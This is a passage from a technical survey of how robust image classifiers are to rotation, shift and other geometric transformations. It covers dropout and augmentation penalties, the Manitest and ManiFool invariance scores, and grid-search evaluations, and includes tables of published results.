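where $s'$ is the rate at which the score changes as the image starts to turn and $s''$ is the rate at which $s'$ changes. Putting this into the squared loss and averaging over the angles gives, to second order,

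$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - s(\theta))^2\big] \approx (y - s)^2 + \sigma^2 (s')^2 - \sigma^2 (y - s)\,s''.$$

The last term vanishes where the classifier already hits its target. The middle term remains, and it penalises any change of the score along the transformation. If $h_j'$ is the rate at which feature $j$ changes as the image turns, the two penalties are

$$\text{dropout: } \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2 \qquad\qquad \text{augmentation: } \sigma^2\Big(\sum_j w_j h_j'\Big)^2.$$

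The dropout penalty depends on the sizes of the features, whereas the augmentation penalty depends on their rates of change. The augmentation penalty also sums over features before squaring, so changes in different features can cancel. If one feature rises as fast as another falls, equal weights on the two add nothing to the penalty.

In 1992, Simard, Victorri and colleagues used a training method called tangent propagation. They computed the derivative of the network's output along the transformation and added its square to the loss, instead of generating rotated copies.

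Adding random noise to the pixels is a poor substitute for rotating the image. Wager and colleagues cite Bishop's result that training on inputs with a little Gaussian noise is equivalent to a form of weight decay. For a linear score, the penalty is $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$, which applies equally to the weight on every pixel. A rotation changes the pixels in a coordinated pattern, so the penalty from augmenting with rotations applies only to weights that respond to that pattern.

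### An example with two features

The expansion above holds only for small transformations, but a simple example shows the same difference for a large one. Suppose a classifier has two features and calls an image a 7 if its score is positive. The features are (1, 1) for an upright 7 and (1, −1) for a rotated 7, and the target score is 2.

| Weights | Score, upright | Score, rotated | Dropout noise variance at p = 0.5 | Total squared error on both |
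|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 4 | 16 |

All three sets of weights are perfect on the upright digit. The dropout penalty is lowest for (1, 1), with which the classifier favors no class for the rotated digit. Training on both orientations instead gives (2, 0), which puts zero weight on the feature whose sign flips. Adding the noise variance for the rotated digit would not change dropout's ranking, because squaring removes the minus sign and the variances are again 2, 4 and 4. Weight decay gives the same ranking, since the sums of squared weights are also 2, 4 and 4.

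Whether dropout helps depends on where training would have ended without it. If the weights would have been (0, 2), dropout helps by moving them towards (1, 1), which raises the rotated score from −2 to 0. If they would have been (2, 0), moving them towards (1, 1) loses a correct answer. If they would have been (1, 1) anyway, dropout only shrinks both weights and leaves the balance between the features unchanged.

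Whether spreading the weights helps also depends on how rotation changes the features. Suppose that rotation sets one feature to 0 and leaves the other at 1. Weights of (1, 1) then give a score of 1, and the right label, whichever feature is lost. With weights of (2, 0) or (0, 2), the score drops to 0 if the feature with the nonzero weight is lost. Spreading the weights therefore helps protect against missing features, which dropout produces in training.

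Rotation, however, can reverse the sign of features as well as remove them, and it can affect many at once. Suppose ten features each have a value of 1 and a weight of 0.2, giving a score of 2. If three of them fall to zero, the score is still 1.4. If rotation reverses six of them, the score falls to −0.4, even though the weight is spread evenly across all ten.

Some features may respond only to tilted strokes. If such a feature is zero on every training image, its weight affects neither the training error nor the dropout penalty, so the weight stays at its random starting value. With a few tilted digits in the training set, the weight would be trained, and dropout might then help. Wager and colleagues simulated a task with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples with an active useful feature, accuracy was 73% with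 dropout and 66% with weight decay. On all test examples, it was 55% with dropout and 53% with weight decay. Dropout did better because a weight adds nothing to the dropout penalty on examples where its feature is zero.

Dropout also stops pushing the weights towards (1, 1) once the training set contains the rotated digit. Minimising the squared error plus the dropout penalty over both orientations gives weights of (1, 0). The score is then 1 in either orientation, which is smaller than the target but has the right sign.

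This calculation treats the features as fixed. In a real network, dropout also changes how the earlier layers learn, and Srivastava and colleagues note that an exact penalty is hard to obtain for deep networks. The calculation is still close to the 2016 set-up, where dropout acted only at the last fully connected layer. It gives no reason to expect a systematic gain in geometric robustness, but it cannot exclude one. Even in linear classification, which regulariser works better depends on the data. In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) construct some data sources that suit dropout better than weight decay and others that suit weight decay better.

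### Dropout on larger networks and under distribution shift

On larger networks, dropout often does not even improve accuracy. In *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization* (2023), applying dropout at one of two positions near the output of four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet changed accuracy by between −0.29 and +0.11 percentage points. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), ordinary dropout at a rate of only 0.1 lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a small network called Swin-F from 76.1% to 73.5%. Repeating the 2016 comparison on such networks would be difficult because there is no large accuracy gain to compare with the change in robustness.

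Using dropout only at the start of training worked better. Swin-F reached 76.6% with dropout in the first 50 of 600 epochs. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* also reports results under distribution shift for a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With early dropout, its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.7% on the ordinary test images, from 63.7% to 65.0% on a newly collected test set and from 36.3% to 37.3% on drawings and other renditions. Accuracy also improved on the other four shifted test sets, one of which contains corrupted images. Accuracy and robustness rose together, although none of these tests isolates rotation, shift or viewpoint. Early dropout also lowered the training loss, so it helped the network fit its data rather than acting as a regulariser in the usual sense.

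The clearest evidence that dropout can improve robustness comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a network already trained on a larger dataset. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) fine-tuned networks trained on ImageNet while dropping 90% of the features just before the last layer. They used four image collections, each divided into four domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and fine-tuned on three domains and tested on the fourth.

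Averaged over the collections, accuracy on the unseen domain rose from 72.0% to 74.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and from 70.5% to 71.4% for ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer. Averaging the outputs of successive versions of a network from one training run, a standard remedy, gave only 72.9% and 70.5%, respectively. ResNet-50's largest gain, from 51.0% to 53.9%, was on photographs of wild animals from different camera sites, where viewpoint varies along with lighting and background.

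Zhang and Bottou's explanation is the insurance argument. If several features each predict the label perfectly, training can stop once it finds one, and the classifier fails in a domain where that feature is missing. Very high dropout forces the classifier to use many features, but those features must already exist. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on one of the collections, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar domains.

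Pretraining mattered just as much. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet using a simple recipe, 90% dropout raised accuracy on the unseen domain from 70.0% to 70.6%. With heavy data augmentation during pretraining, dropout raised it from 72.0% to 74.0%. The augmentation improved accuracy by 2.0 points without dropout and more than tripled the gain from dropout.

These results show that dropout can affect robustness. They don't contradict the 2016 finding, though, because a change from photographs to sketches is not a geometric transformation of the same image, and the digit networks had no pretrained features. Zhang and Bottou also conclude, much as Fawzi and Frossard do, that there is no reason to expect techniques developed for cases where training and test data match to help systematically when the data differ.

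Other forms of dropout select what to drop. *DomainDrop* (2023) suppresses the channels, or filter outputs, that are most sensitive to differences between domains. Applied throughout a ResNet, it reached 86.66% accuracy on unseen domains, 5.66 points above its baseline. *PLACE dropout* (2021), which drops channels in several layers, reached 84.51% on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 82.67% for an earlier method that discards the most dominant features. *DomainDrop* uses information about the unwanted variation to choose which channels to drop, whereas ordinary dropout chooses at random.

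### Regularisers aimed at nuisance variation

A regulariser can also penalise inconsistent predictions directly, but its effect depends on which predictions it compares. *R-Drop* (2021) runs the same image through a network twice, with different units dropped each time, and penalises any disagreement between the two predictions. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer from 83.97% to 84.38%. But both passes use the same untransformed image, so the penalty applies only to disagreement caused by dropout. Using a rotated copy of the image in one pass would make it penalise geometric inconsistency.

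Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019), made a comparison of this kind on the features. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, without dropout or weight decay, using random affine transformations and changes of contrast and brightness. For each layer they computed

$$1 - \frac{\text{distance between the features of an image and its transformed copy}}{\text{average distance between the features of that image and others}},$$

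which equals 1 if the transformation leaves the features unchanged. Ordinary augmentation had not made the features any more stable, by this measure, than the raw pixels. They then put several transformed copies of each image into every training batch and added a penalty on the distances between the copies' features. The features became more stable from layer to layer, and test accuracy went from 91.5% to 92.2%, for about 10% more training time.

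The exception was the top layer, which determines the label. Hernández-García and colleagues suggest that the classification loss dominates there. Stable features in the lower layers do not guarantee a stable label, and the researchers' measure does not include labels, so the size of any gain in geometric robustness is unknown.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports classification accuracy for a method that makes a classifier rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation. The method divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most strengthens the prediction, until the selected regions are enough to support it. It then transforms the image and adds a penalty whenever the corresponding regions no longer rank highest in the same order. The ImageNet accuracies were as follows.

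| Test images | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | ConvNeXt-B, before | ConvNeXt-B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 80.34% | 80.22% | 83.75% | 83.45% |
| Cropped | 72.58% | 72.61% | 78.07% | 77.94% |
| Rotated | 67.65% | 68.34% | 75.38% | 75.22% |
| Affine | 77.82% | 78.45% | 80.04% | 80.83% |
| Rescaled | 75.82% | 76.67% | 78.89% | 79.71% |

The new penalty raised accuracy on transformed images by an average of 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, but lowered accuracy on untransformed images by 0.12 and 0.30 points. One would expect this trade-off from the 2016 conclusion, but the gains are small. Rotation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 12.7 points, and the penalty recovered 0.7 of them. With 50,000 test images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 0.2 points, so the changes for cropping, and for ConvNeXt-B under rotation,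 may be due to chance.

With the penalty, a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, scored 40.87% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show objects in unusual poses and surroundings, compared with 36.55% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on ordinary images also rose, from 82.15% to 82.58%. An older method, which compares heat maps of the important regions, achieved much of the improvement on ObjectNet, reaching 39.12%. Jiao and colleagues also report that ViT-B/16 improved under geometric transformations, but the table they cite for this contains no such results.

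The third approach separates nuisance variation from the information that identifies the class. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (Kirti and Zylberberg, October 2026) penalizes the part of the variation among images of the same class that lies along the directions in feature space where the classes differ. It does not penalize variation in other directions, because the final weighted sum need not depend on it.

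Kirti and Zylberberg trained a ResNet-18 to recognise eight types of blood cell and tested it under 11 kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes of brightness, at five severities. With weight decay alone, average accuracy on the corrupted images was 57.93%. The new penalty raised it to 61.03%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 97.81% to 97.43%. They call the clean results statistically indistinguishable, but the penalty probably does reduce clean accuracy slightly, since the 0.38-point difference is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations between runs.

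Kirti and Zylberberg also measured how much of the variation caused by the corruptions lay along the class directions inside the network. The share was 61% with weight decay alone and 16.3% with the new penalty. They then estimated the ten main directions of corruption on separate validation images and removed them from the features of the test images. This raised the accuracy of the network trained with the new penalty on corrupted images from 60.9% to 69.3%. It made the network with only weight decay less accurate, because removing the corruption also removed information about the class.

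None of the 11 corruptions was a geometric transformation, so the effect on rotation or shift is unknown. The penalty also requires some nuisance variation in the training set. If every 7 in the two-feature example is upright, the features are always (1, 1), so they don't vary within the class and the penalty is zero for all three sets of weights.

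## Manitest and ManiFool, which find the smallest transformation that changes a label

The invariance score measures the size of the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label, so it needs no nuisance distribution. Fawzi and Frossard introduced it in 2015 with a search method called Manitest. Its results led them to conclude that invariance and performance "capture two different properties of classifiers", a year before the dropout experiment. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool, a faster search for larger networks. Both methods need a definition of a transformation's size to determine which one is smallest.

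### A common distance for degrees and pixels

Degrees and pixels can't be compared directly. Kanbak's master's thesis on ManiFool, *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (2017), gives the example of a 90-degree rotation and a 50-pixel shift. The rotation is the larger number in degrees, but in radians it is only about 1.57.

One could instead compare the pictures by taking the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. This works only for small changes. If a white square 10 pixels wide moves one pixel sideways on a black background, ten pixels turn black and ten turn white, so the distance is √20, or about 4.5.

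| Sideways shift | Plain pixel distance | Distance added up along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 pixels | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| 10 pixels | 14.1 | 44.7 |
| 20 pixels | 14.1 | 89.4 |

Once the square has moved ten pixels, its old and new positions no longer overlap, and the plain distance stays at 14.1 however much farther it moves. A classifier that still recognises an object after a long move and a large turn should be rated as more robust than one that can handle only a short move, but the plain distance can be the same for both.

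Fawzi and Frossard therefore use the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path from the original to the transformed image, where every picture along the path is itself a transformed version of the original. If $\gamma(t)$ gives the transformation's parameters as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the path's length is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\| \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \Big\|\, dt = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top G_{\gamma(t)}\, \gamma'(t)}\; dt.$$

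$G$ is the matrix that set the spread of the random transformations in the 2016 experiment. There it described only the neighbourhood of the untouched image, whereas here it is recomputed along the path. For rotation alone it is a single number,

$$G_\theta = \Big\| \frac{\partial I_\theta}{\partial \theta} \Big\|^2,$$

and the distance from upright to an angle $\varphi$ is the integral of $\sqrt{G_\theta}$ from 0 to $\varphi$.

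Suppose that turning a certain 7 by one degree changes its pixels by 0.45, so that $G_\theta$ is about 0.2, and that this rate stays constant. A 20-degree turn then has a length of 9. If the image's magnitude is also 9, the normalised distance is 1. If a one-pixel shift of this 7 changes its pixels by 4.5, a two-pixel shift also has a distance of 1, so a ten-degree turn of this image is as long as a one-pixel shift. For a nearly round 0 of the same magnitude, one degree might change the pixels by only 0.05, and a 20-degree turn would have a distance of 0.11.

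### How Manitest searches

Manitest computes these distances with Fast Marching, an algorithm that works outward from a starting point and reaches nearer points first.

1. Lay a grid over the parameters, with steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotation and 0.1 for scale. Give "no transformation" a distance of 0 and every other grid point a distance of infinity.
2. Among the points whose distance is not yet final, pick the one with the smallest distance and make it final.
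3. Transform the image accordingly and classify it. If the label has changed, stop. The distance divided by the image's magnitude is the score.
4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring points and go back to step 2.

The procedure is much like Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a road network, except that routes may cut across the grid's cells. For the 7 above, the half-pixel shift has length 0.25 and the 9-degree rotation has length 0.45, so a route along the grid lines to the point that combines them has length 0.70. If the two effects don't overlap, the true distance is 0.51, and Fast Marching gives 0.60 on a grid this coarse. A finer grid would bring the estimate closer to the true distance.

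The search visits points in order of estimated distance, so the first label change it finds is the smallest on the grid, but it can miss a smaller one between grid points. With steps of 9 degrees, Manitest gives the same result for a classifier that fails from 1 degree onwards and one that fails from 8 degrees onwards. Fast Marching is guaranteed to converge to the correct distances only when $G$ weights all directions equally. It doesn't here, but Fawzi and Frossard found the estimates accurate in practice.

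The computation a search needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 20 grid points per parameter, two parameters give 400 combinations, four give 160,000, and the six of an affine transformation give 64 million.

### Accuracy and invariance in the Manitest results

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST. Two are support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes to leave the widest possible margin. The linear one uses a flat boundary, and the RBF one uses a curved one. The third is a convolutional network with two hidden layers. The fourth uses a scattering transform, a set of fixed filters designed so that small shifts and deformations barely alter their output.

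| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Convolutional network | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, rotation and scaling | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, all of these together | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last two columns, mainly their shift scores, show that robustness and accuracy are different properties. The two classifiers' accuracies differ by 0.1 points, or ten digits out of 10,000, which is too few to tell which is more accurate, yet changing the scattering classifier's label takes a clearly larger shift. On the white square, the shift scores of 1.7 and 2.1 would correspond to 3.8 and 4.7 pixels. For rotation and scaling, the scattering classifier scores lower, 1.8 against 1.9, but that difference is small on a coarse grid, and the table has no error bars.

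Across large differences in accuracy, however, robustness and accuracy rise together. The linear machine is the worst on every row of the table, and the RBF machine is the second worst.

Scores vary a great deal from image to image. For one handwritten 4, the rotation-and-scaling scores in Fawzi and Frossard's extended abstract are 0.05 for the linear machine, 1.2 for the RBF machine, 1.6 for the convolutional network and 2.2 for scattering. Scattering scores well above the network on this digit, although it is slightly behind on average.

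Fawzi and Frossard also trained convolutional networks with one, two and three layers on CIFAR-10, each time adding a layer on top of the earlier ones and keeping those fixed. The test error fell from 35.6% to 25.0% and then to 22.7%. The third layer improved accuracy only a little, but the invariance scores rose strongly for shifts, for rotation with scaling and for all of them combined. This may be partly because each layer ends with a pooling step, which summarises small neighbourhoods of pixels and discards some information about position. Accuracy and invariance both improved here, so the result shows only that a small gain in accuracy can come with a large gain in invariance. Dropout separates the two more sharply, since it improved one and hardly changed the other.

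Even the three-layer network was fragile. For images with average or lower scores, the transformed image that changed the label was hard to tell from the original, although the network had classified every original correctly.

In a third experiment, Fawzi and Frossard tested data augmentation by adding randomly transformed digits to the support vector machines' training set. They shifted the digits by up to 3 pixels, scaled them by factors from 0.7 to 1.3 and rotated them by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The RBF machine's score for the combined transformations rose by about half. It then scored higher than the convolutional network trained without augmentation and matched the scattering classifier, so a classifier with no geometric structure built in can learn invariance from examples. Fawzi and Frossard don't report test errors for the augmented machines, so the experiment doesn't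 show whether accuracy also changed.

### How ManiFool searches

Manitest has to classify the image at every grid point it passes. ManiFool instead uses the classifier's gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the classifier's output. ManiFool therefore needs a classifier whose output varies smoothly with its input, as a neural network's does.

Let $f$ be the score of the current label minus the score of a rival, so that the label changes once $f$ falls below zero. Following the gradient directly would alter each pixel separately, as in ordinary adversarial attacks, and the result would no longer be a rotated or shifted copy. ManiFool therefore projects the gradient onto the tangent space, the set of directions in which the picture can move under small transformations:

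$$u = -(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla f.$$

Each column of $J$ is the change in the picture as one parameter increases. The product $J^\top \nabla f$ gives the rate at which $f$ changes with each parameter, and $J^\top J$ is the matrix $G$ again. Dividing by $G$ favours the transformations that lower $f$ most for a given change in appearance. For the 7 used earlier, if $f$ drops by 0.09 per degree and 1.8 per pixel, and the two effects don't overlap, the direction is 5 degrees of rotation for every pixel of shift.

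ManiFool tries several step lengths, takes the one that lowers $f$ most, and adds part of the previous step as momentum. The set of transformed images is curved, so a step in a straight line would leave it. The algorithm therefore converts the step into a transformation and applies it. It repeats this until the label changes. For a classifier with many labels, it runs the search against each of the most likely other labels and keeps the smallest transformation it finds.

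ManiFool measures the length of the final transformation by adding up the pixel distances between closely spaced points on a direct path from the original image. Kanbak checked this shortcut against Fast Marching on three random shifts of each of 200 digits. The ManiFool distances were lower by 0.11 on average, against a mean distance of 2.52, and the correlation between the two methods was 0.9988. The check did not include rotation or scaling.

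### ManiFool against Manitest

Kanbak and colleagues ran both searches on 1,000 MNIST digits with the same two-layer network, and computed the distances with the direct path for both. The times are averages per image, measured without a graphics processor.

| Transformations | Parameters | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
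| Shifts and rotation | 3 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scaling | 3 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| All of these | 4 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's scores are 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's, so it missed some of the smaller transformations that Manitest found. With three or four parameters, ManiFool was six to ten times as fast. Manitest took about as long with four parameters as with three, probably because the extra parameter brings a label change closer and the search ends sooner. Kanbak did not run Manitest on affine transformations, where it became impractically slow.

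In the thesis, an earlier version of ManiFool that used only shifts found a label change for just 60.7% of the digits. On the rest, it got stuck at a point where no small step lowered $f$, or it alternated between two labels. Where it succeeded, its average score was 1.63, compared with 1.38 for Manitest. Transformations with more parameters gave it more directions to move in, and its success rate rose to 96% for shifts, rotation and scaling combined and 99.1% for affine transformations. The published algorithm adds momentum partly to prevent such failures.

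The gain in speed made it possible to score networks trained on ImageNet. Kanbak and colleagues used 5,000 images and three families of network. Within the ResNet and VGG families, deeper networks had higher invariance scores. Across families, depth was a poor predictor of invariance, since ResNet-18 was less invariant than the shallower VGG-16. Among the ResNets, accuracy and invariance again rose together. In Kanbak's version of the test, the error fell from 30.2% for ResNet-18 to 26.7% for ResNet-34 and 23.9% for ResNet-50.

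The same experiment also tested the networks on random transformations of a fixed geodesic length. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks under these random transformations, but not consistently under the smallest label-changing ones. Average-case and worst-case robustness can therefore rank networks differently even when both use the same distance.

### Training on the transformations that ManiFool finds

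The images ManiFool produces can also be used for training. Kanbak and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for five more epochs, at half the learning rate, on images that ManiFool had transformed just enough to change the label. For comparison, they continued training other copies on either the ordinary images or randomly transformed ones. The random transformations had the same geodesic length as the median ManiFool transformation, so the two sets of transformations differed mainly in direction.

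The invariance score for affine transformations started at 1.13. After one extra training pass, it was 1.78 with ManiFool's images, 1.55 with random transformations and 1.10 with ordinary images. Extra training alone therefore did not raise the score, and random transformations gave about two thirds of the gain from ManiFool's images. The network trained on ManiFool's images lost 0.6% in test accuracy.

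The network's error rate also fell by more than 20% under random affine transformations of length 2.5. ManiFool had both produced the training images and measured the gain in robustness, so the network might have learned only to defeat ManiFool's search. The random test involves no search, which shows that the gain is real and that robustness increased while accuracy fell.

The loss of accuracy is avoidable. In *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (2019), Paschali, Simson and colleagues applied a version of the method to medical images. They stopped just before the label changed instead of just after, and trained the networks on equal numbers of transformed and original images. The results for a ResNet-18 that classifies skin lesions were as follows.

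| Training images | Ordinary test images | Random affine | Random projective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 73.8% | 65.2% | 43.7% |
| Random rotation and mirroring | 78.6% | 69.6% | 48.2% |
| ManiFool images | 81.3% | 79.0% | 62.6% |

The benefit extended to projective transformations, which also change the perspective, even though ManiFool had supplied only affine examples. Accuracy on the skin-lesion images rose too, though by much less. That collection has only 1,300 images, and almost any extra variation may reduce overfitting in such a small set. This could explain why accuracy rose there but fell slightly on CIFAR-10, which is much larger. The results on mammograms were more uneven. An Inception network's accuracy under random affine transformations was 64.2% with random augmentation and 73.3% with ManiFool images, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 84.5%.

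### Missed transformations and a score without units

A search that misses the smallest label-changing transformation makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Engstrom and colleagues raise this objection to ManiFool. When they plotted a network's loss against rotation and shift, the surface had many peaks, and a method that follows the gradient can stop at the wrong one. In their tests, an exhaustive grid search was much more effective at finding failures than a gradient method, though not the one ManiFool uses. They therefore consider it unclear how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum.

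On small digit networks, ManiFool's transformations were at most 9% larger than Manitest's, far less than the 58% gain from fine-tuning. This is only a partial check, because Manitest's accuracy depends on its grid, and Kanbak reports cases where ManiFool found the smaller transformation. There is no such comparison for ImageNet networks. The size of ManiFool's excess may also vary between networks, in which case small differences in their scores could come from the search rather than the networks.

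Engstrom and colleagues also find the geodesic score harder to interpret than a range of degrees and pixels. "An invariance score of 1.7" has no plain meaning, unlike "correct for every rotation up to 30 degrees". The score also depends on the resolution and brightness of the image, which have little to do with the classifier. Moving the white square by one pixel gives a normalised distance of 0.45. At twice the resolution, the square is 20 pixels wide, the same movement covers two pixels, and the distance becomes 0.63. Adding the same grey to every pixel of a photograph increases its magnitude but hardly affects how much the picture changes when it moves, so the score falls. Fawzi and Frossard take the lower scores on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST as a sign that invariance is harder to achieve on photographs, which may be right, but the scores alone can't establish it.

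None of this affects comparisons between classifiers on the same images, which the score was designed for. But even in those comparisons, a classifier with a higher score may not perform better under ordinary distortion. On skin lesions, Paschali and colleagues report geodesic scores of 2.1 for ResNet, 2.7 for VGG and 3.4 for Inception. But among the networks they trained without augmentation, Inception had the lowest accuracy under random affine transformations, at 55.4%, and VGG had the highest, at 69.9%. This comparison is rough because the scores come from separately trained copies of the networks. On mammograms, ResNet ranked first on both measures.

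### What later work measures instead

Researchers seem to have largely stopped using geodesic invariance scores since Paschali and colleagues. Later work has mostly gone back to choosing a range of transformations and testing the classifier within it. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches for the worst combination of rotation up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10%. Its tool, GeoRobust, divides the range into boxes, tests the centre of each and keeps splitting the most promising ones into thirds. Unlike ManiFool, it searches the whole range, so it is less likely to get stuck at a local minimum, and it needs only the classifier's outputs.

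Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that larger networks tended to be more robust. Two of the classifiers, ResNet50 and Inception v4, had the same accuracy of 78.4% on untransformed images. Under the worst transformations that GeoRobust found, accuracy was 54.0% for ResNet50 and 40.2% for Inception v4.

ManiFool finds a distance at which the classifier fails. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead try to prove that no transformation in a given range changes the label. They bound the values that each pixel can take over the whole range, then check whether any picture within those bounds could receive another label. A successful proof guarantees that the range is safe, but the bounds also include pictures that no transformation in the range produces, so the proof can fail for a network that is robust.

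More recent papers use simpler measures. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) reports performance on a rotated and rescaled test set. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) counts how often the label changes, and adds guarantees based on averaging the classifier's output over random noise. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares the lists of numbers that large general-purpose networks produce for different altered versions of one image, without using labels. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still uses geodesic distance, but to help find a small, meaningful edit that would change a classifier's decision, as a way of explaining that decision.

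## Classifiers with equal test accuracy and unequal robustness to rotation and shift

Testing classifiers over a fixed range of rotations and shifts gives a percentage of images for each, so they can be compared directly. Engstrom and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on MNIST in two ways. The two versions scored 99.31% and 99.34% on the ordinary test set, a difference of three images in 10,000. The researchers then rotated and shifted each test digit in 775 ways and counted it as correct only if the network gave the right label every time. On this test, the first version scored 26.02% and the second scored 96.95%.

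The two versions differed only in their training images. The fragile one was trained on the original digits, and the robust one on digits randomly rotated by up to 40 degrees and shifted by up to 4 pixels. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but their robustness differed by 71 points, far more than sampling error could explain. This is the reverse of the 2016 dropout experiment, in which accuracy changed and robustness hardly did.

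Engstrom and colleagues report one figure per network. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) later found a similar pair after averaging over five training runs, in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They used SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, and trained a network with built-in components for handling spatial transformations, both with and without random rotations of the training images. Its ordinary accuracy was 95.57% with the rotations and 95.53% without. Over the same grid of 775 transformations, it scored 84.21% with the rotations and 13.15% without.

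### Random, gradient and grid searches

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). Testing a finer grid than their 775 transformations would reveal more failures, but probably not many, because accuracy fell only slightly when Yang and colleagues tried 7,500 per image.

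Many errors occur only when rotation and shift are combined. For the standard MNIST network, rotations alone caused errors on 28% of the test digits and shifts alone on 10%, but the two together caused errors on 73%. The network therefore classified at least 35% of the digits correctly under every separate rotation and shift on the grid but misclassified them under some combination of the two, and testing one transformation at a time would have missed these errors.

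The grid search is slow, so Engstrom and colleagues compared it with faster searches. The table gives the accuracy of the standard networks under each one.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
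| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift and repeatedly moves in the direction that most increases the loss. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. This search would put the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy at 63%, but the true figure is below 3%.

Gradient-based search fails because the loss has many local peaks. Engstrom and colleagues doubted ManiFool's search for the same reason. For example, as an image turns, the loss might rise to a low peak at 6 degrees, dip, and then reach a higher peak at 22 degrees, where the label changes. A search that starts at 3 degrees would climb to 6 and stop there without finding an error. On MNIST, the loss has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fool a network also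 don't form one continuous range, so a network that labels an image correctly at 10 and 14 degrees may still mislabel it at 12.

Gradient search works much better when an attacker can change every pixel separately than when the attacker can only rotate and shift the image. Earlier experiments had found that searches over individual pixel values reach local maxima with similar loss wherever they start. The result of a search over one angle and two shifts depends heavily on the starting point.

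Random guessing avoids local peaks, but it misses rare failures. If 20% of the transformations fool the network on some image, ten random draws include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance is about 10%. Most images have only a few transformations that cause an error, so the grid finds many more failures than ten random draws do.

### The cost in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

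Training with random rotations and shifts removed most of the vulnerability to these transformations on MNIST, but not on photographs. The table compares this random augmentation with worst-of-10 training, which applies ten random transformations to each training image and trains on the version with the highest loss.

| Training | Ordinary test images | One random transformation | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
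| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

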